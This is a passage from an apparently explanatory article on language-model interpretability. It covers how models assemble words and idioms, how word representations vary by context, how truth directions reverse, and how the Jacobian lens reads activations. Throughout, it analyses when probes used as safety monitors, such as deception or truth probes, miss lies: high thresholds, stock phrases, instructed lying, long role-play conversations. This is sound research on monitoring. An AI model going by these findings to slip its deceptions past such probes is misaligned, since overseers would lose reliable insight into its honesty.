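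The choice of layer also matters. A layer that is late enough in one model may be too early in another, and longer words need more layers. In Llama 2, a word's representation takes one or two layers to form if the word is split into two tokens, and about six layers if it is split into six. Very late layers are also risky because recovery of the word declines after the middle of the model, possibly because the activation increasingly represents the next word.

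Some words never form properly, even at the right position and layer. Llama 2 handles "advanced" well when it receives "ad" and "vanced", but given "advance" and "d", it predicts continuations such as "raft", as if the "d" had begun a new word. Busigin and Pinter trained a probe to detect such failures from early activations. It reached an AUC of 0.94 on isolated words and 0.97 in running text. They tested it only on the most and least successful fifths of their examples, so it would do worse on the cases in between. They also studied only words that have a single token, because the method needs the unsplit word for comparison. This excludes rare technical terms and names, where failures probably matter most.

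A safety probe can still work if it fails on one word, because it usually reads a whole request or reply. But if the key word in a request is rare, misspelled or in a language that the tokenizer splits into many tokens, a low score may mean only that the model had not assembled the word where the probe was reading. Researchers can test this by inserting the same activation into a prompt to repeat the word. If the model repeats it correctly, the activation represented the word, and the probe missed it for some other reason.

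## Do language models store familiar phrases as wholes?

A model that assembles "patrolling" from "pat" and "rolling" could combine "pick" and "up" in the same way, even though both words are already tokens. Feucht and colleagues searched Llama 3 for such units, and their method picked out "thank you for your understanding", but it is too unreliable to show whether the model stores phrases as wholes. A more direct test adapts the experiment in which listeners were slow to hear "up" in very frequent phrases, using a probe instead of a listener.

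### A probe for "up"

Houghton and colleagues took 1,000 sentences of web text that used "up" as a preposition, as in "up the hill", and not in verb phrases such as "pick up". For each layer, they trained a probe to distinguish the activation at "up" from the activations at other words in those sentences. On new sentences of the same kind, the probes were more than 99% accurate at every layer.

The researchers then applied the probes to verb phrases with "up". They tested OLMo-3 7B, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, on 4,081 phrases in up to 20 sentences each. They also trained three smaller models on 150 million tokens and tested them on 1,039 phrases.

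If a model represented "up" identically everywhere, the score would be equally high in every phrase. If it represented familiar phrases as wholes, the score should fall as phrases became more frequent or more predictable. The phrases varied widely in both respects. In OLMo's corpus, the typical phrase occurred about 44,000 times and the most common one 104 million times. The odds that "up" followed the verb were about 1 to 220 for the typical phrase and 15 to 1 for the most predictable one.

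Houghton and colleagues estimated the effects of log frequency and log predictability together, so each figure below shows the effect of one with the other held constant. The effects are changes in the probe's score per standard deviation, at each model's last layer. The last column is derived from the others.

| Model | Average phrase | Frequency | Predictability | Frequency × predictability | Score two standard deviations up on both |
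|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 8.25 | −1.00 | −2.72 | −0.01 | 0.77 |
| Small model, 125 million parameters | 7.13 | −0.42 | −0.20 | −0.13 | 5.37 |
| Small model, 350 million parameters | 6.46 | −0.71 | −0.23 | −0.12 | 4.10 |
| Small model, 1.3 billion parameters | 8.21 | −0.74 | −0.14 | −0.12 | 5.97 |

In all four models, "up" looked less like the ordinary preposition when its phrase was frequent or predictable. Houghton and colleagues conclude that predictability matters more in larger models, but the table gives little support for this. The three small models were trained on the same text, and predictability has the weakest effect in the largest of them. OLMo differs from them in both training text and size, so either could explain why the effect is much stronger there.

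Results from the last layer are also hard to interpret, because activations there mainly serve to predict the next word. A lower score might reflect what usually follows "pick up" rather than how the model represents the phrase. However, in OLMo and the largest of the small models, the effect of predictability began in early layers, where this explanation is less plausible.

### What a threshold would miss

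For OLMo-3 7B, the fitted line is

score = 8.25 − 1.00 × frequency − 2.72 × predictability − 0.01 × frequency × predictability

with both quantities in standard deviations from the average. An average phrase scores 8.25, a probability of more than 99.9%. A phrase two standard deviations above average on both scores 8.25 − 2.00 − 5.44 − 0.04 = 0.77, or 68%. A monitor that raises an alarm at any score above zero would still catch this phrase. One with a threshold of 4, which corresponds to 98%, would miss it.

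A phrase two standard deviations above average in frequency, with average predictability, scores 6.25, so high frequency alone would not cause a miss at that threshold. But a phrase of average frequency would be missed once its predictability is more than about 1.6 standard deviations above average, because its score drops below 4.

These numbers illustrate a fitted line, and the scores of actual phrases scatter widely around it. The correlation between predictability and score was −0.54, so predictability alone accounts for about 29% of the variation. Few phrases are extreme in both predictability and score. If both followed bell curves, fewer than one phrase in a hundred would be two standard deviations above average on both.

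If probes for other concepts behave the same way, the choice of threshold matters most for stock phrases. A company might set a high threshold on its deception probe to avoid false alarms. The probe could then catch a newly constructed lie but miss "only two left at this price", even though the stock phrase still scored well above zero.

### Has "up" only changed its meaning?

In "give up", the word "up" does not mean upward movement. If "up" has its ordinary meaning less often in predictable phrases than in unpredictable ones, the probe may have scored predictable phrases lower because of that difference in meaning.

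Houghton and colleagues ran a second experiment to address this. They kept the 1,000 prepositions as training examples and added 1,000 words that contain the letters "up", such as "cup" and "puppy", using each word only once. A probe now had to respond to "up" whatever it meant. Frequent phrases again scored lower in all four models, by between 0.71 and 0.84 per standard deviation. The results for predictability were mixed:

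- In OLMo-3 7B, the effect was still large, at −2.00.
- In the model with 350 million parameters, it was −0.87, stronger than before.
- In the model with 125 million parameters, it was indistinguishable from zero.
- In the model with 1.3 billion parameters, it was slightly positive, at 0.14.

The frequency results make it less likely that a change of meaning is the whole explanation, but they don't rule it out. Half of the positive examples were still prepositions, so the probe may still have scored "up" partly by its resemblance to them. A better test would compare phrases that keep the upward meaning, such as "climb up", with equally frequent and predictable phrases that lose it, such as "give up".

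The broader training examples may also have made the probe more robust. In the second experiment, OLMo's fitted score is 4.87 when both quantities are two standard deviations above average, which is over a threshold of 4. Scores from different probes aren't strictly comparable, but this result suggests that more varied examples could reduce such misses.

Whether a low score is a mistake depends on what the probe is for. A probe for upward movement should score low on "give up", just as a probe for violence should score low when a programmer kills a process. But a deception probe should score high on a false "only two left at this price", because the stock phrase is as deceptive as a new sentence with the same content. We can't tell from the "up" experiments which kind of case is more common among the phrases that matter for safety.

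Even if meaning plays no part, the results don't show that models retrieve "pick up" as a whole. Attention routinely adds information from earlier words to the activation at "up", and it may add more when the verb and "up" often occur together. So "up" could have different representations in different contexts even if models built the phrase from its parts, contrary to what Houghton and colleagues argue. The scores also fell gradually, with no point at which phrases began to behave like stored units. The researchers themselves suggest that storage and composition are two ends of a continuum.

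The similarity to human listeners is also partial. The models' scores match the listeners' slowdown on the most frequent phrases, but not their speedup from rare to medium-frequency phrases. A straight line can't represent both the slowdown and the speedup, and the predictability of "up" would not help a probe that reads the word after the model has received it.

### The speech model

Houghton and colleagues repeated the experiment with Whisper-small, a speech recognition model in which an encoder turns sound into activations and a decoder uses them to write out the words. The researchers tested 1,460 phrases and allowed for how long each speaker took to say "up", because speakers tend to shorten words in familiar phrases.

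The decoder followed the pattern of the text models. Its score fell by 0.18 for each standard deviation of frequency and by 0.70 for each standard deviation of predictability. In the encoder, the effect of frequency was negative in the early and middle layers and rose to slightly above zero by the last layer, where neither frequency nor predictability had an effect distinguishable from zero. When the researchers added the "up" sound in words such as "couple" to the training examples, frequent phrases scored reliably higher in the encoder, by 0.19 per standard deviation of frequency. They suggest that frequent instances of "up" vary more in sound, and that the encoder's later layers remove this variation.

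This exception matters because the encoder, like the listeners, works from sound alone. The evidence that speech models store phrases as wholes comes from Whisper's decoder, which is less like a listener. The decoder received the correct transcript, so in this experiment it worked much like a text model.

### "Make a decision" and "bread and butter"

Houghton and colleagues studied one construction in one language. *Light or Full Verb?* (Franzon, Rosàs Gómez and Wanner, 2026) examined another in English, French and Spanish. It covers phrases such as "make a decision", where the noun carries most of the meaning, whereas in "make a cake" the verb has its full meaning. The researchers put five verbs per language into matched sentences of both kinds and tested six models with up to about 3 billion parameters.

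The models generally predicted "decision" after "make" more easily than "cake", and "made" after "a decision was" more easily than after "a cake was". The results for "receive" and its French and Spanish equivalents were less clear. The activations at the nouns also formed two clusters, which in some layers perfectly separated phrases like "make a decision" from phrases like "make a cake".

However, "cake" is also more concrete than "decision". On a five-point scale of concreteness, people had rated the nouns in phrases like "make a cake" 4.82 on average and those in phrases like "make a decision" 3.00. Franzon and colleagues accept that concreteness explains part of the separation. Because their clusters are of nouns, they also don't show whether the model represents "make" differently in the two phrases.

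Word pairs such as "bread and butter" avoid this problem, since both orders contain the same words. People order common pairs mainly by experience and rare ones by general preferences, such as putting the shorter word first. Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025), in *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences*, tested eight models on 594 pairs, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama 3 with 70 billion. For each pair they computed

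log-odds = log( P("A and B") / P("B and A") )

where A is the word that comes first in the alphabet. They then estimated how far the log-odds depended on the share of each order in a large corpus, and how far on a score that combines people's general preferences.

For a pair of average frequency that occurs only in alphabetical order, the log-odds in the largest Llama 3 model are 0.04 + 5.00 × 0.5 = 2.54, so the model gives that order about 13 times the probability of the reverse. The strongest possible general preference would add 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. None of the eight models showed a reliable effect of general preferences, even though some of the pairs were as rare as "alibis and excuses".

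Models can learn general patterns of word order in other cases. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) cites experiments in which a model learned a construction from indirect evidence after researchers removed it from the training text. For example, a model can learn that "a beautiful five days" is acceptable from phrases such as "a few days". Models may therefore have general preferences about pairs but not use them for pairs they have already seen, a possibility that Houghton, Sagae and Morgan could not exclude.

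*Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with corpora in eight languages, using the same 75 pairs of concepts in each language. The models usually favoured the more common order of a pair, but they were less accurate in matching how strongly the corpora favoured it.

The researchers then trained probes on the model Qwen3-4B to predict how strongly the corpus favours one order of a pair. They kept all translations of a pair in the same split of the data, so a probe could not succeed by recognizing a pair it was trained on in another language. The best correlation between predicted and actual strength was 0.58, in layer 14. A probe that used only about 12 of the activation's 2,560 numbers still reached 0.52. When the researchers added this probe's direction to the activations, the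 model's preferences mostly weakened, whichever order it had favoured.

This is evidence that the model has a general signal for how fixed a pair is, and that the signal influences its output. Such a signal is different from a stored copy of "bread and butter". The probe may also partly rely on other properties of fixed pairs, such as their frequency. A text-only baseline would help to check this.

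None of these results shows whether a model stores familiar phrases as wholes or only predicts the next token. A model that had learned only that "butter" often follows "bread and" would also favour the usual order. Idioms are more informative because a model can't get from "kick" and "bucket" to "die" by combining the words' ordinary meanings.

### Inside an idiom

Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, traced how Google's Gemma 2 2B processes eight English idioms. He compared the activation at the end of "That was a piece of cake" with the activation at the end of "That was easy", using

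cosine similarity = x·y / (|x| |y|)

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. By layer 4, the similarity was about 0.6 for the idiom and below about 0.45 for variants such as "a slice of cake". The model had apparently begun to represent the idiom's meaning.

To find the components responsible, Gomes replaced parts of the computation for the idiom with the corresponding parts for a variant and checked whether the similarity fell. Attention combined the idiom's words mainly in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning emerged in layers 3 to 5. Nearly all of this happened at the idiom's last word, just as models assemble a multi-token word at its last token.

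One attention head in layer 2 contributed to six of the eight idioms, but it had learned links between particular words rather than a direction common to all idioms. How strongly a head attends to an earlier word depends on the product of a vector for the current word and a vector for the earlier one. In four idioms with the same grammar, this product was between 70 and 81 for words that belong together, such as "kicked" and "bucket", and between 0 and 50 for mismatched words, such as "missed" and "bucket". Gomes looked for a common direction only in this head, so the model might still have one elsewhere.

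In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Oh et al. (2025) studied 245 idioms that could also be meant literally. They gave models unfinished sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so", which might continue with "old" if he dies or "angry" if he kicks a container. For each idiom, they added up the probabilities of 20 continuations that fitted the figurative meaning and, separately, of 20 that fitted the literal one.

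In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the researchers replaced the layer 1 attention output at the idiom's words with an average over all the idioms. The total probability of the figurative continuations fell by 0.30, and the total for the literal ones rose by 0.16. Such replacements had little effect from layer 4 onwards. They also copied the outputs of the early feed-forward layers and 20 attention heads from the idiom into "He would kick the container because he was so". On average, this raised the figurative total by 0.17 and lowered the literal total by 0.29, while copying the outputs of random components changed almost nothing.

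The literal meaning was still available. In the middle layers, the activation at "because" favoured the figurative meaning, but literal information also reached the final prediction directly from the idiom's words. When an earlier sentence made the literal meaning the right one, the early layers still retrieved the figurative meaning, though less strongly, and attention in later layers shifted the balance towards the literal one. People seem similar in this respect, since speakers who say "kick the bucket" also seem to activate the ordinary meaning of "bucket".

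Oh and colleagues caution that these interventions can push a model into states it never reaches in normal use. Still, results from two methods and several models consistently indicate that the figurative meaning forms in the early layers. The models may store a phrase less as a single entry than as a set of links between its words, together with feed-forward weights that supply the meaning.

A phrase can also acquire a meaning of its own without a stored entry. Bonial and colleagues found that models, like people, could generalize the meaning of a new expression after seeing it used once, but only people could reason about two such expressions in combination.

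A probe's result on an idiom will therefore depend on which word it reads. At "kick", the model hasn't yet processed "bucket", so a probe for violence may respond as it would to an ordinary kick. At "bucket", the activation carries both the literal and idiomatic meanings, and at "because" the balance between them depends on the layer. Averaging the scores over the whole sentence could falsely flag violence when a man has died of old age.

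## Does a word keep the same representation from one context to the next?

Most words change meaning less between sentences than "bucket" does in "kick the bucket". "Walk" is a noun in "a long walk" and a verb in "they walk home", but it means much the same in both. A single probe for verbs works well if the representations of "walk" and "run" change in the same way from noun to verb. If each word's representation changes in its own way, the probe detects only what the changes have in common.

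### Splitting an activation into parts

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured how far words change alike. For each word i and grammatical class c, they averaged a model's activations over the sentences in which the word belongs to that class. They then split each average into four parts:

M[i,c] = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i,c)

Here μ is the average over all words and classes. The word effect α(i) is the word's average minus μ, and the class effect β(c) is the class's average minus μ. The interaction γ(i,c) is the remainder, which is specific to that word in that class.

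Suppose an activation were a single number, with these averages:

| | Noun | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| walk | 5 | 1 |
| run | 3 | 3 |

The overall average is 3. Both words also average 3, so there is no word effect. Nouns average 4 and verbs 2, so the class effect is +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs. If both words changed by the same amount between noun and verb, each would be 4 as a noun and 2 as a verb. The interaction is the difference between the actual values and these, which is +1 for the noun "walk" and the verb "run", and −1 for the verb "walk" and the noun "run". A probe that had learned the class effect would put its threshold at 3. It would classify both uses of "walk" correctly, but both uses of "run" would fall on the threshold.

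Real activations contain many numbers, so the two uses of "run" might differ in another number. For example, "talk" might also average 3 in both classes, while a second number is +2 for the noun "run" and −2 for the verb, but −2 for the noun "talk" and +2 for the verb. Any weight a linear probe puts on this second number helps with one word and hurts with the other. A probe trained only on "run" would easily separate the noun from the verb.

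Each average comes from a limited number of sentences, so chance differences between sentences could be mistaken for an interaction. To prevent this, the researchers split the sentences into two halves, computed the parts separately for each half and counted only what the halves had in common. On artificial data, the method recovered about 10% when the true interaction was 10%, and it typically found no interaction when there was none.

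### Word, class and interaction in six models

The researchers used 78 English word forms that occur as both nouns and verbs, and 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. They tested the three small models from the study of "up" and three Pythia models of similar size, which had trained on about 300 billion tokens. At the last layer, the three parts had these shares:

| | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
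|---|---|---|
| Word effect | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Class effect | 5–10% | 4–8% |
| Interaction | 10–25% | 5–9% |

For nouns and verbs, the interaction was 10 to 13% in the models trained on little text and 23 to 25% in the Pythia models. Model size made little difference within either family. More training text may therefore lead to more word-specific structure, although the two families also differ in design.

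These shares describe averages over many sentences. In the noun and verb data, the word effect accounts for 19 to 36% of the variation between individual tokens, the class effect for about 2 to 3%, and the interaction for 3 to 8%. The remaining 56 to 72% is specific to the context.

The class direction is nearly independent of word identity, since removing it leaves more than 99% of the word effect intact. The interaction is less separate from the word and class effects. For nouns and verbs, 11 to 24% of it lies in directions shared with those effects, 3.5 to 9.7 times the share expected by chance.

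To test whether the interaction carries information about class, Houghton and colleagues removed the class direction from every activation and trained a separate probe for each word. In the largest Pythia model, these probes distinguished noun uses from verb uses with 94% accuracy, and subjects from objects with 84%. With shuffled labels, accuracy was about 50%. Removing the class direction gives nouns and verbs the same average activation, so a linear probe shared by all the words would have almost nothing left to use, but the activations still contained class information specific to each word.

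The probes' 94% accuracy may depend a good deal on neighbouring words. "Walk" often follows "to" as a verb and "a" as a noun, and attention carries information about such words into the activation at "walk". A baseline given only the text of the preceding word might also do well, but the researchers did not report one. To check whether context alone could explain the interaction, they predicted each activation from the one before it, using the same formula for every word. These predictions accounted for 8 to 21% of the interaction, so it is more than a copy of the preceding context. However, this check concerns the averages, not the probes' accuracy.

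Some word-specific structure may arise simply because networks are nonlinear. The researchers trained small networks on artificial languages, including some in which word and class never interacted. For those languages, the widest nonlinear networks still showed a detectable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The interaction typically made up only 0.6% of the structure, far less than in the language models.

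### What a shared probe would miss

These results support a direction for verbs that is nearly the same for every word. A probe on that direction misses whatever the model represents separately for each word. The researchers did not test a shared probe on the original activations, so the experiments don't show how many verbs it would misclassify. The shared direction may be enough to classify most words without the information that the interaction adds.

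Deception might work the same way, though this is an inference from the findings on grammar. Topics would take the place of words, and "honest" and "deceptive" would take the place of noun and verb. Lies about prices and lies about broken laptops might then share a direction, while each also had features of its own. If so, a probe trained on many topics would learn mainly the shared direction and would do worst on topics where that direction was weak.

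But models need grammar to predict almost every word, and they rarely need to track deception. Even within grammar, the interaction was roughly twice as large for nouns and verbs as for subjects and objects. The grammatical results are therefore a reason to check whether models represent deception differently from topic to topic, but we can't use them to estimate how large the difference is.

### Two senses of one word

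A word such as "bank" can mean different things in different contexts, but a model starts from the same vector each time. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) describes a theory in which this vector is approximately an average of hypothetical vectors for the word's senses, weighted by how common each sense is. The model then has to use the context to determine which sense applies.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes a search in Pythia models for attention heads that connect an ambiguous word such as "lamb" to a clue such as "marinated". In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025), Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into candidate features. They found that attention and deeper layers help separate a word's senses. Autoencoders that did better on the usual technical measures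 did not necessarily separate the senses better.

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) traced the separation through the layers of three models by measuring the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between each word's activations in two sentences. In Qwen2.5-32B, the typical distance between unrelated meanings was 0.38 in early layers, 0.63 in middle layers and 0.42 in late layers. The distance also peaked in the middle layers of the two smaller models. In all three models, distances between related senses followed much the same course as those between unrelated meanings, although people seem to store the two differently.

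The model's predictions, by contrast, were furthest apart in the last layers. When the researchers moved a late-layer activation from one sentence to the other, about 95% of the top ten predicted tokens matched those of the sentence it came from. So the late activations still distinguish the two uses, even though they look more alike by cosine distance. This partly follows from the model's design, because it computes its prediction at each position from the final activation there. But the result does show that cosine distance can understate a difference that the model uses. A linear probe might still detect that difference, since it can give more weight to the numbers that distinguish the two uses.

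It is less clear how much of the distance reflects meaning. In one of the example sentences, "The bank of the river was muddy", the model can't use "river" when it processes "bank", so any distance at "bank" must come from the preceding words. As a control, Scott and colleagues compared words in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In the middle layers of a Llama model, the distance was 0.22 for the words in reordered sentences and 0.55 for the ambiguous words. But the reordered sentences share all their words, while the sentences with ambiguous words are about different things, which could account for some of the larger distance. A stricter control would compare "bank" in the same sense across two unrelated sentences.

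If models separate senses in this way, a violence probe could in principle avoid flagging a sentence about a programmer killing a process, as long as it reads a position after the words that show which sense of "kill" is meant.

### When a direction reverses

A probe can also fail when every word keeps its meaning. Researchers have studied this most closely with probes trained to separate true statements from false ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on plain statements was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUC in layers 4 to 10 was about 0, so it ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. A probe that had learned whether "Paris" and "France" belong together would make this mistake on "Paris is not in France". In the middle layers, the probe handled negation well.

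*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that such failures depend more on the model than on the probe. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) summarize its findings that more capable models have consistent truth directions and that probes trained on factual statements also work on questions about a passage and on summaries. But for negation, the test counted any AUC above 0.5 as success, which is a low threshold for a monitor.

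Instructions can reverse a truth direction too. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether statements were true, and told it either to answer honestly or to lie. For each condition and layer, they computed the direction from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. The two directions were roughly parallel at first, began to separate around layer 9 and were nearly opposite by the later layers. The researchers summarized the change as

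r = largest value of (cᵢ − cⱼ)

where cᵢ is the cosine similarity of the two directions at a layer in the first half of the model, and cⱼ the similarity at a layer in the second half. The score can range from 0 to 2. A fall from 0.9 to −0.55, for instance, gives 1.45, which was the average over 148 different prompts telling the model to lie.

Because r takes the largest difference between any two layers, noise alone can make it fairly high. Questions whose answers the model didn't know scored 0.88, although the researchers had expected no rotation. Prompts that told the model to agree with the user's mistaken opinion scored 1.16, but shuffling the true and false labels produced scores at least that high 63% of the time. The result for lying is much stronger (p < 0.0001).

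The same pattern appeared in a task unrelated to truth. Alice and Bob sit facing each other, a plant stands on Alice's left, and the model has to say on which side Alice or Bob sees it. The left–right direction rotated by 1.40 between questions about Alice's view and questions about Bob's. Yang and colleagues propose that the model first represents the fact and then transforms it to fit the task. A simpler description is that late layers represent the answer the model is about to give. If so, a late-layer "truth" probe trained on honest answers, which match the facts, would label a false statement true whenever the model was about to say "True".

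The researchers also found signs of rotation when they gave the model an incentive instead of an instruction, such as by casting it as a salesperson who had to close a sale. They trained a classifier on the path that activations took through the layers to distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed lies. It was 90% accurate on explicit instructions and 77% accurate on instructions with new wording. Classifiers trained on explicit lies reached 68% in the sales-type scenarios, where chance was 33%. Following activations across layers therefore recovers some, but far from all, of what a fixed direction loses.

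Supplying a document also changes these directions. Adarsh and colleagues had four models support or refute statements, with and without a relevant document. In early layers, the direction from false to true completions differed by nearly 90 degrees between the two conditions. The angle was smallest in the middle layers but never reached zero. It was larger when the document contradicted what the model had learned in training. For any single statement, however, swapping the true and false labels would reverse both directions and leave the angle between them unchanged. The experiment therefore measures how a document changes the difference between supporting and refuting a statement, which may not be the same as truth.

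### Over a conversation

A probe's ability to detect a lie can depend on the lie's position in a conversation as well as its content. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) trained probes on single statements and applied them to the last activation of scripted chats. The probes worked well on short chats that ended with a false statement, but poorly when a little more conversation followed it. Adding a fixed closing phrase asking the model to look for lies greatly improved the results. A phrase asking it to count letters helped too, though less, so part of the benefit came from giving every chat the same ending. They also centred the activations separately for each chat format, which a monitor that sees one conversation at a time could not do directly.

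*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest changes. The researchers gave Google's Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, each followed once by "Yes" and once by "No", and trained a probe to recognize the factually correct answer. After a message announcing "opposite day" and examples of reversed answers, the probe's scores reversed. They then trained a better probe on examples with and without opposite day, so that it could not simply follow the answer the instructions called for.

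They measured the new probe by its margin:

margin = sum over questions of (score of the correct answer − score of the wrong answer)

If the correct answer to a question scores 3 and the wrong one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, the question adds −3, because the probe now scores the wrong answer higher.

The researchers inserted scripted conversations before the questions. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras, the energy centres of some religious traditions, and finally calls itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but turned negative for questions on the topic of the conversation. The accuracy of the model's own answers changed in a similar way:

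| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The activations for one topic had moved to the opposite side of the probe's direction. The direction itself had not reversed, since the probe still worked on general facts. An operator who tested the probe with general questions during the conversation would therefore find nothing wrong. Choosing another layer would not help either, because the reversal appeared about a third of the way through the model, as soon as the probe could read factuality, and persisted in later layers.

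Lampinen and colleagues attribute the reversals to role-play, and doubt that the model changes its underlying beliefs. When a script had the model argue both sides of a debate about its consciousness, the scores switched back and forth with the side it was arguing. Science fiction stories, which the model could treat as plainly fictional, had much less effect. After the chakras conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticized its earlier replies partly restored the scores. If they are right, the probe measures what is true for the role the model is playing, so it could miss a falsehood that the model treats as fact in that role.

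The effect was weaker in a model with 12 billion parameters and almost absent in one with 4 billion. The researchers tested only a few conversations, some of them extreme, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

The effect of an intervention can also reverse. Without a conversation, adding a related direction to the activations made the model more likely to answer "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same addition made "yes" less likely, while after the consciousness conversation it had roughly its original effect. A method that passes a test in one long conversation may fail in another.

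Sparse autoencoders have a related problem. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that they implicitly treat the concepts in a text as independent from one token to the next, and the number of active concepts as roughly constant. But in a conversation, later tokens depend on earlier ones and concepts accumulate. The paper proposes instead splitting each activation into a part that can be predicted from earlier tokens and a part that is new.

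## How much of a model's internal state can be read as a list of words?

Every probe described so far starts with a property that researchers chose and labelled. A lens ranks all the tokens in a model's vocabulary by how well they fit an activation, so researchers don't have to choose or label anything in advance. If models have word-like concepts, a good lens should list them, and editing an item on the list should change what the model does. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, passes this test for many concepts, but the words it lists account for at most a tenth of the variation in an activation.

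### The logit lens

To predict the next token, a model multiplies its final activation by the unembedding matrix, a table with one row of weights for each vocabulary token. The logit lens applies the same table to an activation from an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here h is the activation, norm rescales it to a standard size, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The token with the highest probability is the one the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

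*J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face article, applies the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, on the unfinished sentence "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue with the number of legs, the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. At layer 15 and for some layers after it, the lens mostly lists fillers such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

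The logit lens does badly in earlier layers because the same concept can have a different direction there. Suppose each activation had two numbers. The final layer stores "spider" in the first and "legs" in the second, but a middle layer swaps them. The middle-layer activation (1, 3) represents mostly "spider", but the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 1 and "legs" a score of 3, which become probabilities of 12% and 88%. Swapping the two numbers before applying the lens would correct the error.

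### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate such a correction for every layer:

1. They run the model on a text and record its activations.
2. They calculate how a tiny change to each number in an activation would change each number in the final activations, at the same position and all later ones. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian.
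3. They average these tables over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. The result is one table, J, per layer.
4. They multiply a new activation by J and then proceed as in the logit lens.

The formula is therefore

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

In the example with two numbers, J would exchange them. If J left the activation unchanged, the formula would be the logit lens.

The averaging separates what a direction generally makes the model more likely to say from its effects in a single text. Suppose that slightly strengthening a direction raises the score of "spider" by an average of 0.2 across 1,000 texts. In one of those texts, a question about legs, it also raises the score of "eight" by 3, but it has no effect on "eight" in the others. The average effect on "eight" is 0.003, so the lens associates the direction with "spider".

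Multiplying W_U by J gives one direction for each token. Apart from rescaling, an activation's score for a token is a weighted sum, as in a linear probe, so the J-lens amounts to one linear probe for each token in the vocabulary. Each probe is named after the token that its direction makes the model more likely to produce.

For the sentence about webs, the J-lens lists "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to 24, several layers before it appears in the logit lens. "Legs" and "claws" follow at layer 25. This is one example, but Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known hidden steps, and the J-lens recovered more of those steps in every set.

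An older method, the tuned lens, also corrects each layer, but it learns its correction by predicting the model's final output and tends to skip the intermediate steps. On a question that leads through Mars to the answer "red", the tuned lens lists "red" from 38% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the J-lens lists "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains why in one of the three invited commentaries in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A correction learned from correlations includes whatever the model usually goes on to compute. The J-lens is based on changes to an activation that are too small to set off that later computation, so it stays closer to what the activation contains now.

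In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens produces mostly noise, and in the last few it lists the next token. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether early activations contain nothing the model could say or the lens fails to read them. Models begin to assemble words and idioms in early layers, so the J-lens may show only the result of that process.

### Exchanging one concept for another

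A word on the list shows only that the activation resembles that word's direction. To test whether the model uses the direction, Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of the activation lies along each of two J-lens directions, then swap the two amounts and leave the rest unchanged. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would end up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant".

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". After the exchange, it answers "6". The researchers repeated the test on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as identifying the spider here, and chose a random replacement from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models they tested, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

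If the direction for "spider" overlapped with the direction for "8", swapping the first would change the answer directly, and these results would mean little. To check for this, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the hidden step took effect about 17% earlier in the layers, so the model seems to have used "spider" before it had computed "8".

A word-like concept also has to be reusable. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the same edit to Claude's internal state, replacing "France" with "China", changed its answers to questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "yuan". If Claude had a separate representation of France for each kind of question, that edit should have changed at most one answer.

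Other concepts were less reusable. Gurnee and colleagues tried sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The exchange produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. At normal strength, it succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with numbers. It mostly failed where the original concept was weak along its J-lens direction before the exchange. The model may compute with small numbers without any unit it could put into words, or it may have units for them that don't line up with the directions for "three" or "four". The evidence for word-like concepts is strong for countries, but we can't assume that every common word has a matching concept.

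### Words the model does not say

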